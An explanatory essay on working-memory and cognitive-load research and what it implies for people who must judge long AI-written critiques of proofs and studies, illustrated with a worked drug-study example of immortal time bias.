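# Cognitive load limits on absorbing long technical critiques in one evaluation session

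## What an evaluator must do with a long critique

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the small store that keeps information available while a person thinks with it. Psychologists introduced cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain how the demands of a lesson affect what students can absorb, and most of the evidence still comes from studies of students.

Cognitive load theory is now also relevant to people who evaluate the work of AI systems. These systems produce proofs, programs and analyses that most people cannot check unaided. One remedy is to have a second AI system write a critique, which explains an alleged flaw in the work. A human evaluator reads the critique and decides whether the flaw is real. How much the evaluator can absorb in one evaluation session, meaning one continuous sitting, matters because an evaluator who loses track of a correct critique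 may accept the faulty work.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explain why AI developers expect to need such help. They see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI systems at human level, and infer that supervision gets harder as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to have both AI and people do the oversight. The plan doesn't show that people with such help reach better verdicts, but a fairly small body of experiments measures this directly.

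An evaluator must confirm or reject a reported flaw that they could not have found themselves. Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, because the evaluator can follow a single argument to a particular place instead of searching the whole work. But the critique may itself be wrong. An AI critic can misread a passage or describe a flaw that does not exist, and do so as fluently as in a correct critique. A student with a textbook can usually assume that the explanation is right and concentrate on absorbing it. An evaluator has to absorb the explanation while doubting it, and can err by dismissing a real flaw or accepting an imaginary one.

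### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased internal model had largely written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company sorted them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the top tier of the company's chatbot. But researchers expect that human validation could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

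For many of the proofs, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, which leaves more than half without a machine-checked proof. Tom's Hardware gives 300 results, which is also about 42% of 722, so the two figures may come from the same count.

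A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and the company revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who caught the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A critic can point out a flaw this small in one line, but to confirm that it undermines the arguments in all three manuscripts, an evaluator has to know how each argument depends on the sign.

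Specialists found even sorting the manuscripts hard. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his own area of number theory and found seven relevant and one with a Lean verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the list of abstracts, about forty pages long, was overwhelming. These are remarks to journalists, not measurements, but they come from people far better prepared than most evaluators will be.

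Machine checking does not make the human reader unnecessary, though for some proofs it may come close. Translating a proof into Lean so that a machine can check it can be an enormous job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an AI-generated proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. The translation can also differ from the original. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version does not correspond to the written paper. The machine check therefore did not cover the paper's argument, although Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid but different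 solution. For most other work, such as a medical study, no complete check of this kind exists.

### Reading, understanding and reaching a verdict

An evaluator must read a long critique, understand it and judge it correctly. A person can succeed at one of these without the others, so an evaluator who has read to the end has not necessarily dealt with the critique.

Even an expert can read a technical text without understanding it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. The colleague tried to read the paper and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He had the expertise and the interest but still could not follow the argument. He also could not tell whether the proof was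 right, since an unintelligible proof may still be correct.

To understand a text, a reader has to organise its ideas, combine them with prior knowledge and form a mental model. *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tyre pump: as the piston moves up, the inlet valve opens, the outlet valve closes and air comes in. A reader can repeat that description without forming the model, but needs the model to work out what happens if the outlet valve sticks open.

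People are poor judges of which of these they have. Castro-Alonso and colleagues note that students who get pictures with a text may overestimate their understanding because the pictures make the material feel fluent or familiar. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) similarly warn in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on the use of AI in research, that after a long exchange with an AI system, a researcher can mistake familiarity with a line of reasoning for a grasp of it. An evaluator's report that a critique "made sense" is therefore rather weak evidence even that the evaluator understood it.

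Verification here means correctly judging whether the alleged flaw exists. An evaluator can do that without understanding the critique. If half the critiques are right, someone who tosses a coin will judge about half of them correctly, so an experiment on evaluators has to compare their accuracy with that of guessing. It is more troubling that an evaluator may understand every step of a critique and still be wrong to accept it, because one premise misdescribes the work.

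Studies of students can establish only a limited amount about evaluators, because a test after a lesson measures what the student learned from a correct explanation. It seems reasonable to expect that someone who cannot build a mental model of a critique will judge it badly, but this is an inference, since the test does not measure judgment.

### Memory and load

Length is a poor measure of how demanding a critique is. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a brief AI output can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. They offer no data for this, but cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect it.

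In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) review cognitive load theory, which they helped to build. The theory rests on the difference between working memory and long-term memory. Working memory can handle only a little new information at once (a few items, by most estimates) and loses it quickly. Long-term memory holds what a person has already learned, and the theory treats its capacity as unlimited. When someone draws on organised knowledge from long-term memory, the limits on working memory effectively disappear for that material.

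The limits of working memory disappear for familiar material because people store knowledge in schemas. A schema is an organised body of knowledge in long-term memory that a person can use as a single unit. A chunk is a group of items that working memory treats as one item. Sweller and colleagues give the example of the written word "characteristics". A fluent reader of English takes it in as one thing, but someone just learning to read English sees a row of unfamiliar squiggles and has to work out how they combine, which may be enough to overwhelm working memory.

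In cognitive load theory, difficulty depends mainly on element interactivity, the number of ideas a reader must consider together because each makes sense only in relation to the others, rather than on the number of words or facts. A long list of twenty unrelated facts can have low element interactivity because the reader can take the facts one at a time.

Intrinsic load is the demand the subject matter places on a reader, given what the reader already knows. It changes only when the material the reader must master or the reader's knowledge changes. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, and a better presentation can remove it. For example, if a critique refers to an equation forty pages back in the original work, the evaluator has to keep the critic's point in mind while searching for the equation, and the search contributes nothing to the verdict. Copying the equation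 into the critique would remove that load, but the mathematics would be just as difficult.

Researchers have tested a classroom version of this remedy many times, by placing text next to the part of a diagram that it explains. They usually report the benefit as an effect size, written d or g. To calculate d, they divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If one group averages 65 on a test, the other averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. g is nearly the same, but corrects for small samples. Castro-Alonso and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found d = 0.72 in favour of placing text and picture together, and the other found g = 0.63. An effect of 0.72 is considered large in education. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that the average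 student who saw text and picture together outscored about 76% of the students who saw them apart. Yet several recent studies that reused the earlier materials, exactly or with slight changes, found no difference, so the benefit is less dependable than one would expect from these averages.

Another weakness in the evidence for cognitive load is that, as Sweller and colleagues acknowledge, many of the early experiments did not try to measure it directly. Researchers used the theory to design a better lesson, and if students learned more from it, they counted that as support for the theory. So when someone attributes a failure to overload, they are often guessing from the poor result. Likewise, an evaluator who gets a critique wrong may have faced too many interacting ideas, but may also have lacked a fact or been careless.

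### A drug study and a critique in six steps

An invented study illustrates the evaluator's task. It follows 1,000 patients to find out whether a drug prevents deaths. The drug does nothing. Doctors first give it on day 30, and 200 patients die before then. Of the 800 survivors, 400 take the drug and 400 do not, and a quarter of each half die later. The study reports its results in two groups.

| Group in the study | Patients | Deaths before day 30 | Deaths from day 30 on | Reported death rate |
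|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 | 0 | 100 | 100/400 = 25% |
| Untreated | 600 | 200 | 100 | 300/600 = 50% |

On these figures the drug appears to halve the risk of death. An AI system reads the study and produces a critique:

1. The authors labelled patients "treated" if they ever took the drug.
2. Doctors gave the drug only from day 30.
3. So nobody who died before day 30 could end up with the label "treated".
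4. All 200 early deaths therefore count against the untreated group.
5. This produces the reported rates of 25% and 50%.
6. Counted from day 30, when each group had 400 living patients, both groups stand at 25%.

The critique is correct. Epidemiologists call the error immortal time bias, because the labelling guarantees that "treated" patients survive the first 30 days. A reader who has seen it before may recognise the whole pattern from the first two steps, but other readers must put it together from the parts. Although no step needs more than simple division, they can agree with each sentence and still be unable to say afterwards why the untreated group looks so much worse.

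Fully understanding the argument would not settle the verdict either. Another study might start counting at day 30, with 400 treated and 400 untreated patients, and record 100 deaths in the first group and 200 in the second. Its death rates would also be 25% and 50%. An AI critic that overlooked the starting date could make the same argument against this study, and it would read just as smoothly, but it would be false because the study's figures include no early deaths. The evaluator can tell the two studies apart by the size of the untreated group, which is 600 in the flawed study, including 200 people who died before anyone could have given them the drug.

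An evaluator can check the first two steps separately against the study's description of its methods. The later steps are harder to check separately, because the third makes no sense without the first two, and the 50% in the fifth depends on who belongs to the untreated group and why. Which steps must the evaluator hold in mind together?

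## How many interacting ideas a reader can hold at once

Since the 1950s, psychologists have lowered their usual estimate of working memory capacity from about seven items to about four. Each estimate depends on the conditions of testing, and neither comes from studies of people reading arguments. Studies of how many variables a person can relate in a single judgement also found a limit of about four. These studies are closer to the evaluator's task, because the steps of a critique make sense only in relation to each other.

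### From seven items to four chunks

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) made the number seven famous, drawing on two different kinds of experiment. In one, people heard one tone at a time and identified it from a numbered set. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made many mistakes with fourteen and could reliably tell apart only about six. Across many such judgements, such as loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, the average limit was about 6.5 categories. In the other kind, people took in a list of digits and repeated it at once, and they managed about seven. Miller did not claim that the two limits had a common cause, and suspected that all the sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

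The tone experiments have little to do with reading a critique, because the listener had to keep only one tone in mind and the difficulty lay in telling it from similar ones. The digit experiments are more relevant, but their figure of "about seven" is a memory span, which is the length of list that a person can repeat correctly half the time. In *Benchmarks for Models of Short Term and Working Memory*, Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), a group of sixteen specialists, tried to agree on the findings that every theory of working memory should explain. They report that virtually all healthy adults have a span of more than four familiar items and almost none a span of more than ten, but that people get only three to five items right nearly every time. An evaluator needs the stricter standard, because someone who loses part of the argument half the time can't give a dependable verdict.

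Even these figures include some help from memory strategies, which Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, set out to exclude in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). A person who hears eight digits may silently repeat five while attending to the other three, so the total overstates what attention can hold. People also group items into chunks. In Cowan's example, inspired by Miller, a reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the twelve-letter string "fbicbsibmirs" has only four things to remember.

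Cowan therefore looked for experiments in which people could neither rehearse items nor group them. Some experimenters showed a large array of items too briefly to rehearse. Others made people repeat a single word aloud while the list was presented, or used the same few items on every trial so that new groupings were hard to find. Cowan also counted experiments in which accuracy or speed dropped abruptly once the number of items passed about four. Under these conditions, the average capacity was three to five chunks, and individuals ranged from two to six.

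Some researchers doubt that there is one such number. Cowan listed seven rival views, including that the limit is on time rather than quantity, that different kinds of material have separate limits, and that capacity varies too much between tasks for any general estimate. Oberauer and colleagues, including Cowan, call three to four chunks a "conditional" benchmark because it appears regularly only if one accepts researchers' assumptions about what counts as a chunk. The benchmark seems well supported as an average for simple, familiar items.

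Evaluators, though, can probably hold fewer than four ideas. Cowan left out tasks in which people have to store both items and the intermediate results of their own thinking. In one such task, people compare each new item in a long series with the one that came, say, three places earlier. This is hard even at three places because they must keep updating what they hold in mind. Reading a critique is similar, since the evaluator has to remember the earlier steps while working out whether the next one follows. In a related experiment that Oberauer and colleagues describe, people remembered numbers in a set of boxes and changed them by arithmetic as instructions came in. They performed perfectly with no more than three boxes.

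Distraction makes it even harder to hold ideas in mind. When people have to count backwards after hearing a short list, they typically forget fastest in the first 15 to 18 seconds and much more slowly after that. An evaluator who stops to do a calculation may forget part of the argument in about the same time, although they can reread a written critique.

### How many variables a person can relate

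Remembering four separate facts and seeing how they bear on one another are different abilities. In 1998 the psychologist Graeme Halford, with William Wilson and Steven Phillips, proposed a measure for the second ability called relational complexity, which is the number of things a person has to relate in a single decision. "Larger than" relates two things, subtraction relates three numbers (5 − 2 = 3), and a proportion relates four (4/8 = 12/24).

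People avoid high relational complexity when they can. To check that 4/8 = 12/24, most would work out that 4/8 is 0.5, then that 12/24 is 0.5, and then compare the results, which never takes more than three numbers at once. Halford and his co-authors call this segmentation. They also describe conceptual chunking, in which a person collapses several related things into one but can then no longer see the relations among them. Someone who remembers only "0.5" can no longer say what would happen if the 8 became a 16.

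Some material cannot be understood one piece at a time. In their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips give the example of two sentences: John is smarter than Stan, and Tom is smarter than John. The first sentence alone leaves John in first or second place, and the second alone leaves him in second or third. Only someone who considers them together can put John second. They add that the load depends on what a person must process in any one step, not on the total amount of information in the task. By their analysis, a person can put eight items in order without relating more than three at a time.

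To find the limit, an experimenter needs problems that people can neither segment nor recognise. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain used statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour, and nobody can state the effect of freezing accurately without mentioning the flavour. In a three-way interaction, the difference between the flavours depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. In a four-way interaction, the effect of the icing depends on a fourth variable, and so on. An accurate description of any of these interactions has to include every variable.

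The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data used in the study. Each problem showed bar graphs of fictitious data on an everyday topic, with an incomplete written description. Participants had to pick the wording that made the description fit the graphs, and the researchers timed them.

More complex problems usually have more to read as well, so the researchers had to separate complexity from length. They gave every variable two values, so a two-way interaction took four bars and a three-way interaction took eight. They then compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which together had the same eight bars and about the same amount of text. They compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems in the same way. If people did worse on the single, more complex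 problem, length could not be the reason.

The design also limited chunking. The data were made up, so no participant could recognise a pattern from past work. The researchers worded the descriptions so that people would treat the simplest difference, such as the preference for fresh cake over frozen, as one unit, and then consider how the other variables changed it. Participants still chunked, but the wording steered them all towards the same chunk and left the remaining variables to interact.

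Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account, reports that their confidence also fell, and that after the four-way and five-way problems they made remarks such as "I kept losing information". According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, one comment on the four-way problems was "everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

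This was a small experiment with one kind of problem, so it doesn't establish four as a general limit. It still resembles verification more closely than the studies of students do, because participants could consult the graphs and were scored on whether they chose a description that was true of the data, not on whether they remembered a lesson. They were also practised at reading such graphs, and less practised people might fail at a lower number. An evaluator must also question the description. Since performance was already falling at four, a critique that requires readers to relate three things at a time is probably much safer than one that requires four.

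Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that the limit of four items a person can keep active in working memory is related to the limit of four relationships between items in reasoning. If they are right, better notes alone would not be enough for an evaluator who has every fact available but cannot relate them.

### Counting the elements

In the cake experiment, the researchers knew how many variables interacted because they had built the problems. With ordinary material, someone has to estimate element interactivity by counting the elements that interact.

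In 1994, John Sweller and Paul Chandler introduced a simple method of counting everything in the material that a beginner would have to combine. Suppose a student has to solve a/b = c for a. The student multiplies both sides by b, which gives ab/b = cb, and then cancels b on the left, which leaves a = cb. Theorists usually count each symbol and each operation, so this derivation has 28 elements for a beginner but only one for someone who already knows the whole procedure.

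The contrast between 28 and one is why nobody can count elements from the text alone. An element is whatever a particular reader can treat as a unit, so the person counting needs to know what the reader knows. In practice, researchers rely on a test of prior knowledge or a teacher's judgement, and both are rough.

Beginners can learn algebra even though the derivation has 28 elements and working memory has a capacity of four chunks. Cognitive load theorists explain that a student with a finished solution in front of them can attend to a few elements and ignore the rest for a while. When there is too much to combine, people may learn the parts by rote first and put them together later. An element in this count is evidently not the same unit as a chunk in Cowan's experiments, so dividing 28 by four does not show that the derivation exceeds working memory seven times over. The count can only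 suggest that one piece of material is more demanding than another for the same reader.

Even that comparison involves judgement. Cognitive load theorists have counted four interacting elements for a novice memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram: the area, the base, the height and the multiplication. Yet they counted only one for memorising the much longer formula sin(A + B) = sin(A)cos(B) + cos(A)sin(B), reasoning that a student can memorise each part independently. It's not obvious why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the parallelogram. Elements are even harder to count in prose. A medical passage about a rare genetic syndrome was given a count of at least 16, although several of its sentences just list symptoms, which a reader could take one by one.

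The count also depends on how the reader approaches the task. Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare an equation with this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? With the days numbered from Sunday as 1, the puzzle has the same structure as x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so the answer is 4, or Wednesday. The equation is easy because people have learned to solve it in small steps. The puzzle is much harder because they must first find the steps, which requires grasping the whole structure. An evaluator has less of this planning to do when a critique sets out its steps in order than when it states the same facts in a jumble.

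### A count for the drug-study critique

The six-step critique of the drug study is an example. For each step, the count below lists what a reader new to the error must keep in mind to see that the step follows. This includes earlier steps and figures from the study, but not anything the step itself states. The count is illustrative and does not measure anyone's memory.

| Step | Words in the step | What the reader must bring to it | Items |
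|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule for the label "treated" | 11 | Nothing | 0 |
| 2. The drug starts on day 30 | 8 | Nothing | 0 |
| 3. Nobody who died early is "treated" | 14 | The labelling rule (step 1); the day-30 start (step 2) | 2 |
| 4. All 200 early deaths are "untreated" | 10 | Nobody who died early is "treated" (step 3); every other patient is "untreated" | 2 |
| 5. Reported rates of 25% and 50% | 9 | Treated group: no early deaths (step 3), 100 later deaths, 400 patients. Untreated group: 200 early deaths (step 4), 100 later deaths, 600 patients | 6 |
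| 6. Both rates are 25% from day 30 | 16 | 100 later deaths among the treated; 100 later deaths among the untreated; the reported rates, for contrast (step 5) | 3 |

Step 5 is the hardest part of the critique. It has the longest list, though it is one of the two shortest steps. Step 6 has the most words but is easier because it states most of what the reader needs, so length is a poor guide to difficulty here. The critic could have made step 5 easier, though longer, by including the sums 100/400 and (200 + 100)/600.

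Most people can't relate six items at once, but a reader can work out the treated group's rate from three of them, then the untreated group's rate from the other three, and then compare 25% with 50%. This is segmentation again, and it works because the two rates don't interact until the comparison. Understanding why the labelling creates the gap is harder, because the reader has to connect the rates with the reason every early death was counted in the same group.

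Most readers will manage that by compressing the first four steps into a single idea, such as "the early deaths were all counted in the untreated group". This leaves room for the figures but leaves out the labelling rule on which the idea depends. If the AI critic misread that rule, the compressed idea would be false, but the later steps would still seem to follow from it. An evaluator should therefore check the steps behind a compressed idea before relying on it.

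The most important item in the list for step 5 is the number of untreated patients, 600, because it distinguishes this study from the sound one with the same reported rates. An evaluator who forgets this number can still repeat the whole argument, but may accept the same critique of a study where it is false.

Someone else might count differently. The two sets of 100 later deaths could be one item ("100 in each group"), which would bring step 5 down to five. An epidemiologist who recognises immortal time bias might need only one item, the name of the error, plus a look at the figures to confirm it. Cognitive load theorists describe their counts as estimates and generally design experiments around very large differences, because small ones are unlikely to show up. The gap between two items and six may be too small to rely on. The count is most useful for finding the step where a critic should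 explain more.

### Measuring the load itself

A count of interacting ideas describes the material for an assumed reader. To find out how hard an actual reader is working, researchers need evidence from that reader, and they have used three main kinds.

The most common measure of mental effort is a self-rating made after the task, often on a nine-point scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992. Self-ratings are easy to collect and barely interrupt the work, but they give a single number for the whole task. In the drug critique, a rating at the end would combine the easy opening with the difficult fifth step. It also wouldn't show what caused the effort. Longer questionnaires have separate questions about the difficulty of the subject and the clarity of the explanation, although a confused reader may not know which caused the confusion.

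Researchers can also give people a simple second task while they read, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If they respond slowly, the reading has presumably left little spare capacity. Cowan mentions a 1984 study in which Guttentag used this kind of task with children and found that rehearsing a list took less of their attention as they matured. A second task can track the load as it rises and falls, which would suit a critique with one hard step. But it takes up some capacity itself and may cause the overload that researchers want to observe.

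Physiological measures do not require the extra task. When people concentrate, their pupils widen, and their heart rhythm and the electrical activity of their brain change. These signals are continuous, but they have other causes too, such as light for the pupils and anxiety for the heart. An evaluator may well feel anxious when much depends on the verdict. Researchers also cannot use any of these signals to separate intrinsic load from extraneous load.

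Halford and colleagues set the complexity of each problem in advance and recorded accuracy and speed, so their main result doesn't depend on anyone's report of effort. The participants' falling confidence is consistent with that result, but confidence is a judgement about one's answer, not a direct measure of load.

### Is the theory circular?

If the only evidence that a lesson overloaded students is that they learned less from it, then overload doesn't explain why they learned less. Researchers need a measure of cognitive load that is independent of how much students learned. The educational researcher Ton de Jong was among those who raised this problem, in a 2010 critical review of cognitive load theory.

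An older version of the theory made the problem worse by including a third kind of load besides intrinsic and extraneous. This was germane load, which was supposed to be the useful effort of building schemas. If one group of students reports more effort than another, a researcher can call the extra load germane if that group learns more and extraneous if it learns less, so the theory doesn't predict which will happen.

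Sweller and colleagues have since redefined germane load. In their 2019 review, it refers to the working memory resources that a person devotes to intrinsic load, rather than a third source of load that adds to the total. These resources shrink when extraneous load takes up more working memory. Since only intrinsic and extraneous load now add to the total, researchers can't explain an awkward result by attributing the effort to a third kind. The new definition still doesn't provide a way to measure load.

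Counting elements is a stronger reply, because researchers can do it before anyone takes a test. In four experiments on learning to use computer programs, Sweller and Chandler tested two improvements to teaching materials: putting related text and diagrams together, and removing redundant explanation. Both improvements had large effects when the count of interacting elements was high, but the effects disappeared when it was low. Overload predicts that pattern, since better presentation should matter little to a reader with capacity to spare. The count did not come from the test scores, so the reasoning in this case is not circular.

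The count can become circular again because it depends on what the reader already knows. When students cope easily with material that has a high count, a theorist can always say that they must have known more than expected and that the true count was lower. Juan Pascual-Leone made a similar charge against relational complexity, calling chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". Halford, Wilson and Phillips answered that a researcher needs an independently verified account of how people carry out the task, and that interacting variables cannot be processed one at a time, whatever the researcher assumes. They added that their analysis had predicted effects of complexity before anyone observed them, for example in balance-scale problems.

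Their answer is convincing where researchers fix the account beforehand, as in the cake experiment. It is weaker for ordinary prose, where two people may count the same passage differently and neither knows exactly what the reader has in memory. The count for the drug critique would face the same test. It predicts that readers new to the error will slow down at step 5, and that those who give a wrong verdict will tend to have lost track of one of that step's six items. If readers had trouble at step 1 instead, the count would be wrong, and revising it afterwards to fit would make the reasoning circular again.

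## Why a written critique can be longer than working memory

People can follow a whole book even if working memory holds only about four chunks. A reader on page 300 of a novel can understand a remark that depends on something from page 12, and mathematicians follow proofs that run to hundreds of pages. The limits that Cowan and Halford found therefore can't be limits on the length of a critique, and they don't by themselves justify a maximum number of steps.

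In 1995 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled readers store the meaning of earlier text in long-term memory and keep in working memory only what they need to find it again. They called this long-term working memory.

### Finished parts and the cues that bring them back

The theory grew out of research on people with exceptional memories. In a review, *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, Delaney (2018) describes a 1973 experiment in which a beginner, a strong player and a master saw chess positions for five seconds and then tried to rebuild them. The master did much better than the others on realistic positions, but all three did about equally badly on random ones. The experimenters thought the master was keeping a few large chunks in short-term memory. In later experiments, players still remembered a position after an interruption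 that should have stopped them rehearsing it, which suggested they had already stored it in long-term memory.

Ericsson and Kintsch argued that skilled readers do something similar. Ledoux and Gordon, in *Interruption-similarity effects during discourse processing* (2006), give a clear account of the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The reader holds the wording of a sentence in working memory for long enough to work out what it means.
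2. The reader connects that meaning with the earlier text and with what they already know, and stores the result in long-term memory as part of an organised structure.
3. The wording can now fade. Working memory keeps only some cues, which are reminders linked to the stored material.
4. When a later sentence mentions something related, it supplies a cue, and the reader quickly recovers the stored part.

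In the drug-study critique, a reader who has understood step 3 can store the conclusion that nobody who died early could count as "treated". The phrase "early deaths" in step 4 then reminds the reader of that conclusion, so they don't have to keep repeating it in between. A critique can have many more than four steps if the reader can finish each part and find it again later.

This works only if the reader has a large body of relevant knowledge to connect new material to, has reliable cues for retrieving that material, and knows the task well enough to anticipate what they will need later. *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension* (Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, 1999) therefore describes long-term working memory as available to experts in their own domain. Being expert enough at reading to follow a newspaper, as most adults are, doesn't make someone an expert in the statistics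 of drug trials.

Evaluators have particular trouble anticipating which details they will need later. Someone who doesn't yet see why the starting date matters has no reason to take special note that the untreated group had 600 patients. Remembering a critique is also not enough to judge it. Delaney mentions a woman with no chess experience who learned to memorise chess positions in 50 hours. She could use what she had stored to put the pieces back on the board, but not to play the game.

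### What happens when something interrupts a reader

Interrupting readers can test whether they hold earlier text in working memory or long-term memory. If it is in working memory, doing a few sums in the middle of a paragraph should make them forget it. If it is in long-term memory, they should need only a moment to recall it and continue.

Murray Glanzer and his colleagues began experiments of this kind in 1981. Their participants read a paragraph one sentence at a time and did addition or a counting task between sentences. They typically took 300 to 400 milliseconds longer to read the next sentence, but answered questions about the paragraph as well as people who had read it without a break. Interrupting them with unrelated sentences had the same effect as addition. Seeing the last sentence or two again helped readers resume, but a reminder of the paragraph's theme did not. Glanzer concluded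 that working memory holds the recent wording of a text. Ericsson and Kintsch instead interpreted the delay as the time it takes to retrieve something from long-term memory with the right cue.

McNamara and Kintsch, in *Working Memory in Text Comprehension* (1996), tried to make it harder for readers to recover from interruptions. They had 72 students read eight-sentence paragraphs aloud, half on familiar topics such as body fat and half on unfamiliar ones such as Fourier transformations. The interruption was either an unrelated sentence or an arithmetic problem. It came either after each sentence or in the middle of it, usually between the subject and the verb, when the reader had only a fragment to store. The table gives the extra reading time per sentence, in milliseconds, compared with uninterrupted reading.

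| Text | Interruption | After the sentence | Mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Unrelated sentence | 410 | 543 |
| Familiar | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 1,132 |
| Unfamiliar | Unrelated sentence | 249 | 1,262 |
| Unfamiliar | Arithmetic | 859 | 1,784 |

McNamara and Kintsch compared the 410 milliseconds in the first row with the 1,262 and 1,784 for mid-sentence interruptions of unfamiliar text. They argued that students without the background knowledge had no organised structure to return to and had to search their memories, which takes one to two seconds. Their explanation may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity. Arithmetic after a sentence of familiar text already slowed reading by a full second, perhaps because switching from sums to reading takes time. The statistical support is also modest. The general test of whether familiarity changed the effect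 of interruptions was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.095), although a narrower, planned comparison was (p = 0.03).

A delay of a second or two hardly matters to someone who will spend an hour on a critique, but the memory results are more worrying. After reading, the students wrote down everything they could remember. Interruptions made no difference to how much they recalled, but students who read about familiar subjects recalled 30% of the ideas, compared with 16% for those who read about unfamiliar ones. Unlike these students, an evaluator can look back at the page, but one who is new to the subject will probably have to do so much more often.

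Ledoux and Gordon found that the kind of interruption matters too. In two experiments with 128 students in all, they alternated the sentences of two short passages. This slowed reading most when the passages were of the same type, such as two stories or two pieces of history. An evaluator who keeps switching between a critique and the paper it criticises also alternates between similar texts, so this may disrupt reading more than a phone call would. However, the students in these experiments weren't checking one text against the other.

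### The dispute over comprehension

Ericsson and Kintsch concluded from Glanzer's results that reading "can be completely disrupted for over 30 s with no observable impairment" of later comprehension. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues, in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension* (2015), objected that the earlier questions were too easy to reveal any harm, because a reader could answer each one from a single sentence. One question, for example, was about an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter. To answer it, a reader only had to recognise a fact, without connecting it to the rest of the passage.

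Foroughi and colleagues used passages and questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The questions asked about things like the author's attitude or what a reader could infer, so answering them required combining information from different parts of the passage. Twenty-four students each read four passages of four paragraphs, one paragraph at a time, with no time limit on the reading or the questions. In two of the passages, they did 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs.

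Out of 16 questions in each condition, the students answered an average of 10.8 correctly without interruptions and 9.04 with them. No student did better with interruptions. The researchers report an effect size of d = 2.37, but they evidently divided by the spread of the differences between each student's two scores. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves, as in the classroom studies of text and pictures, gives about 0.85, which is still a large effect.

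In a second experiment, with 24 more students, the researchers also asked questions that required only recognition. Interruptions lowered the average comprehension score from 5.42 to 4.38 out of eight but left the recognition score almost unchanged, at 6.46 compared with 6.50. In a third experiment, another 24 students each read under every condition, including one with a blank screen for 15 seconds before each interruption. They averaged 5.63 on comprehension without interruptions, 4.54 with interruptions, and 5.58 when the pause came before each interruption. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that readers need working memory to connect the parts of a text, and that the pause had given the students time to finish doing so.

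Delaney and Ericsson replied in *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension* (2016) that the theory could accommodate these results. They argued that the interruptions made stored information harder to reach without erasing it, so readers had to restore their access when they resumed. They pointed out that interrupted readers still answered most of the questions that other readers could. In the first experiment, interrupted readers scored 84% as high as uninterrupted readers. Some of their correct answers must have been guesses, since the sample questions offer five answers, but the figure is still about three-quarters after subtracting from each score the 3.2 marks that pure guessing would earn.

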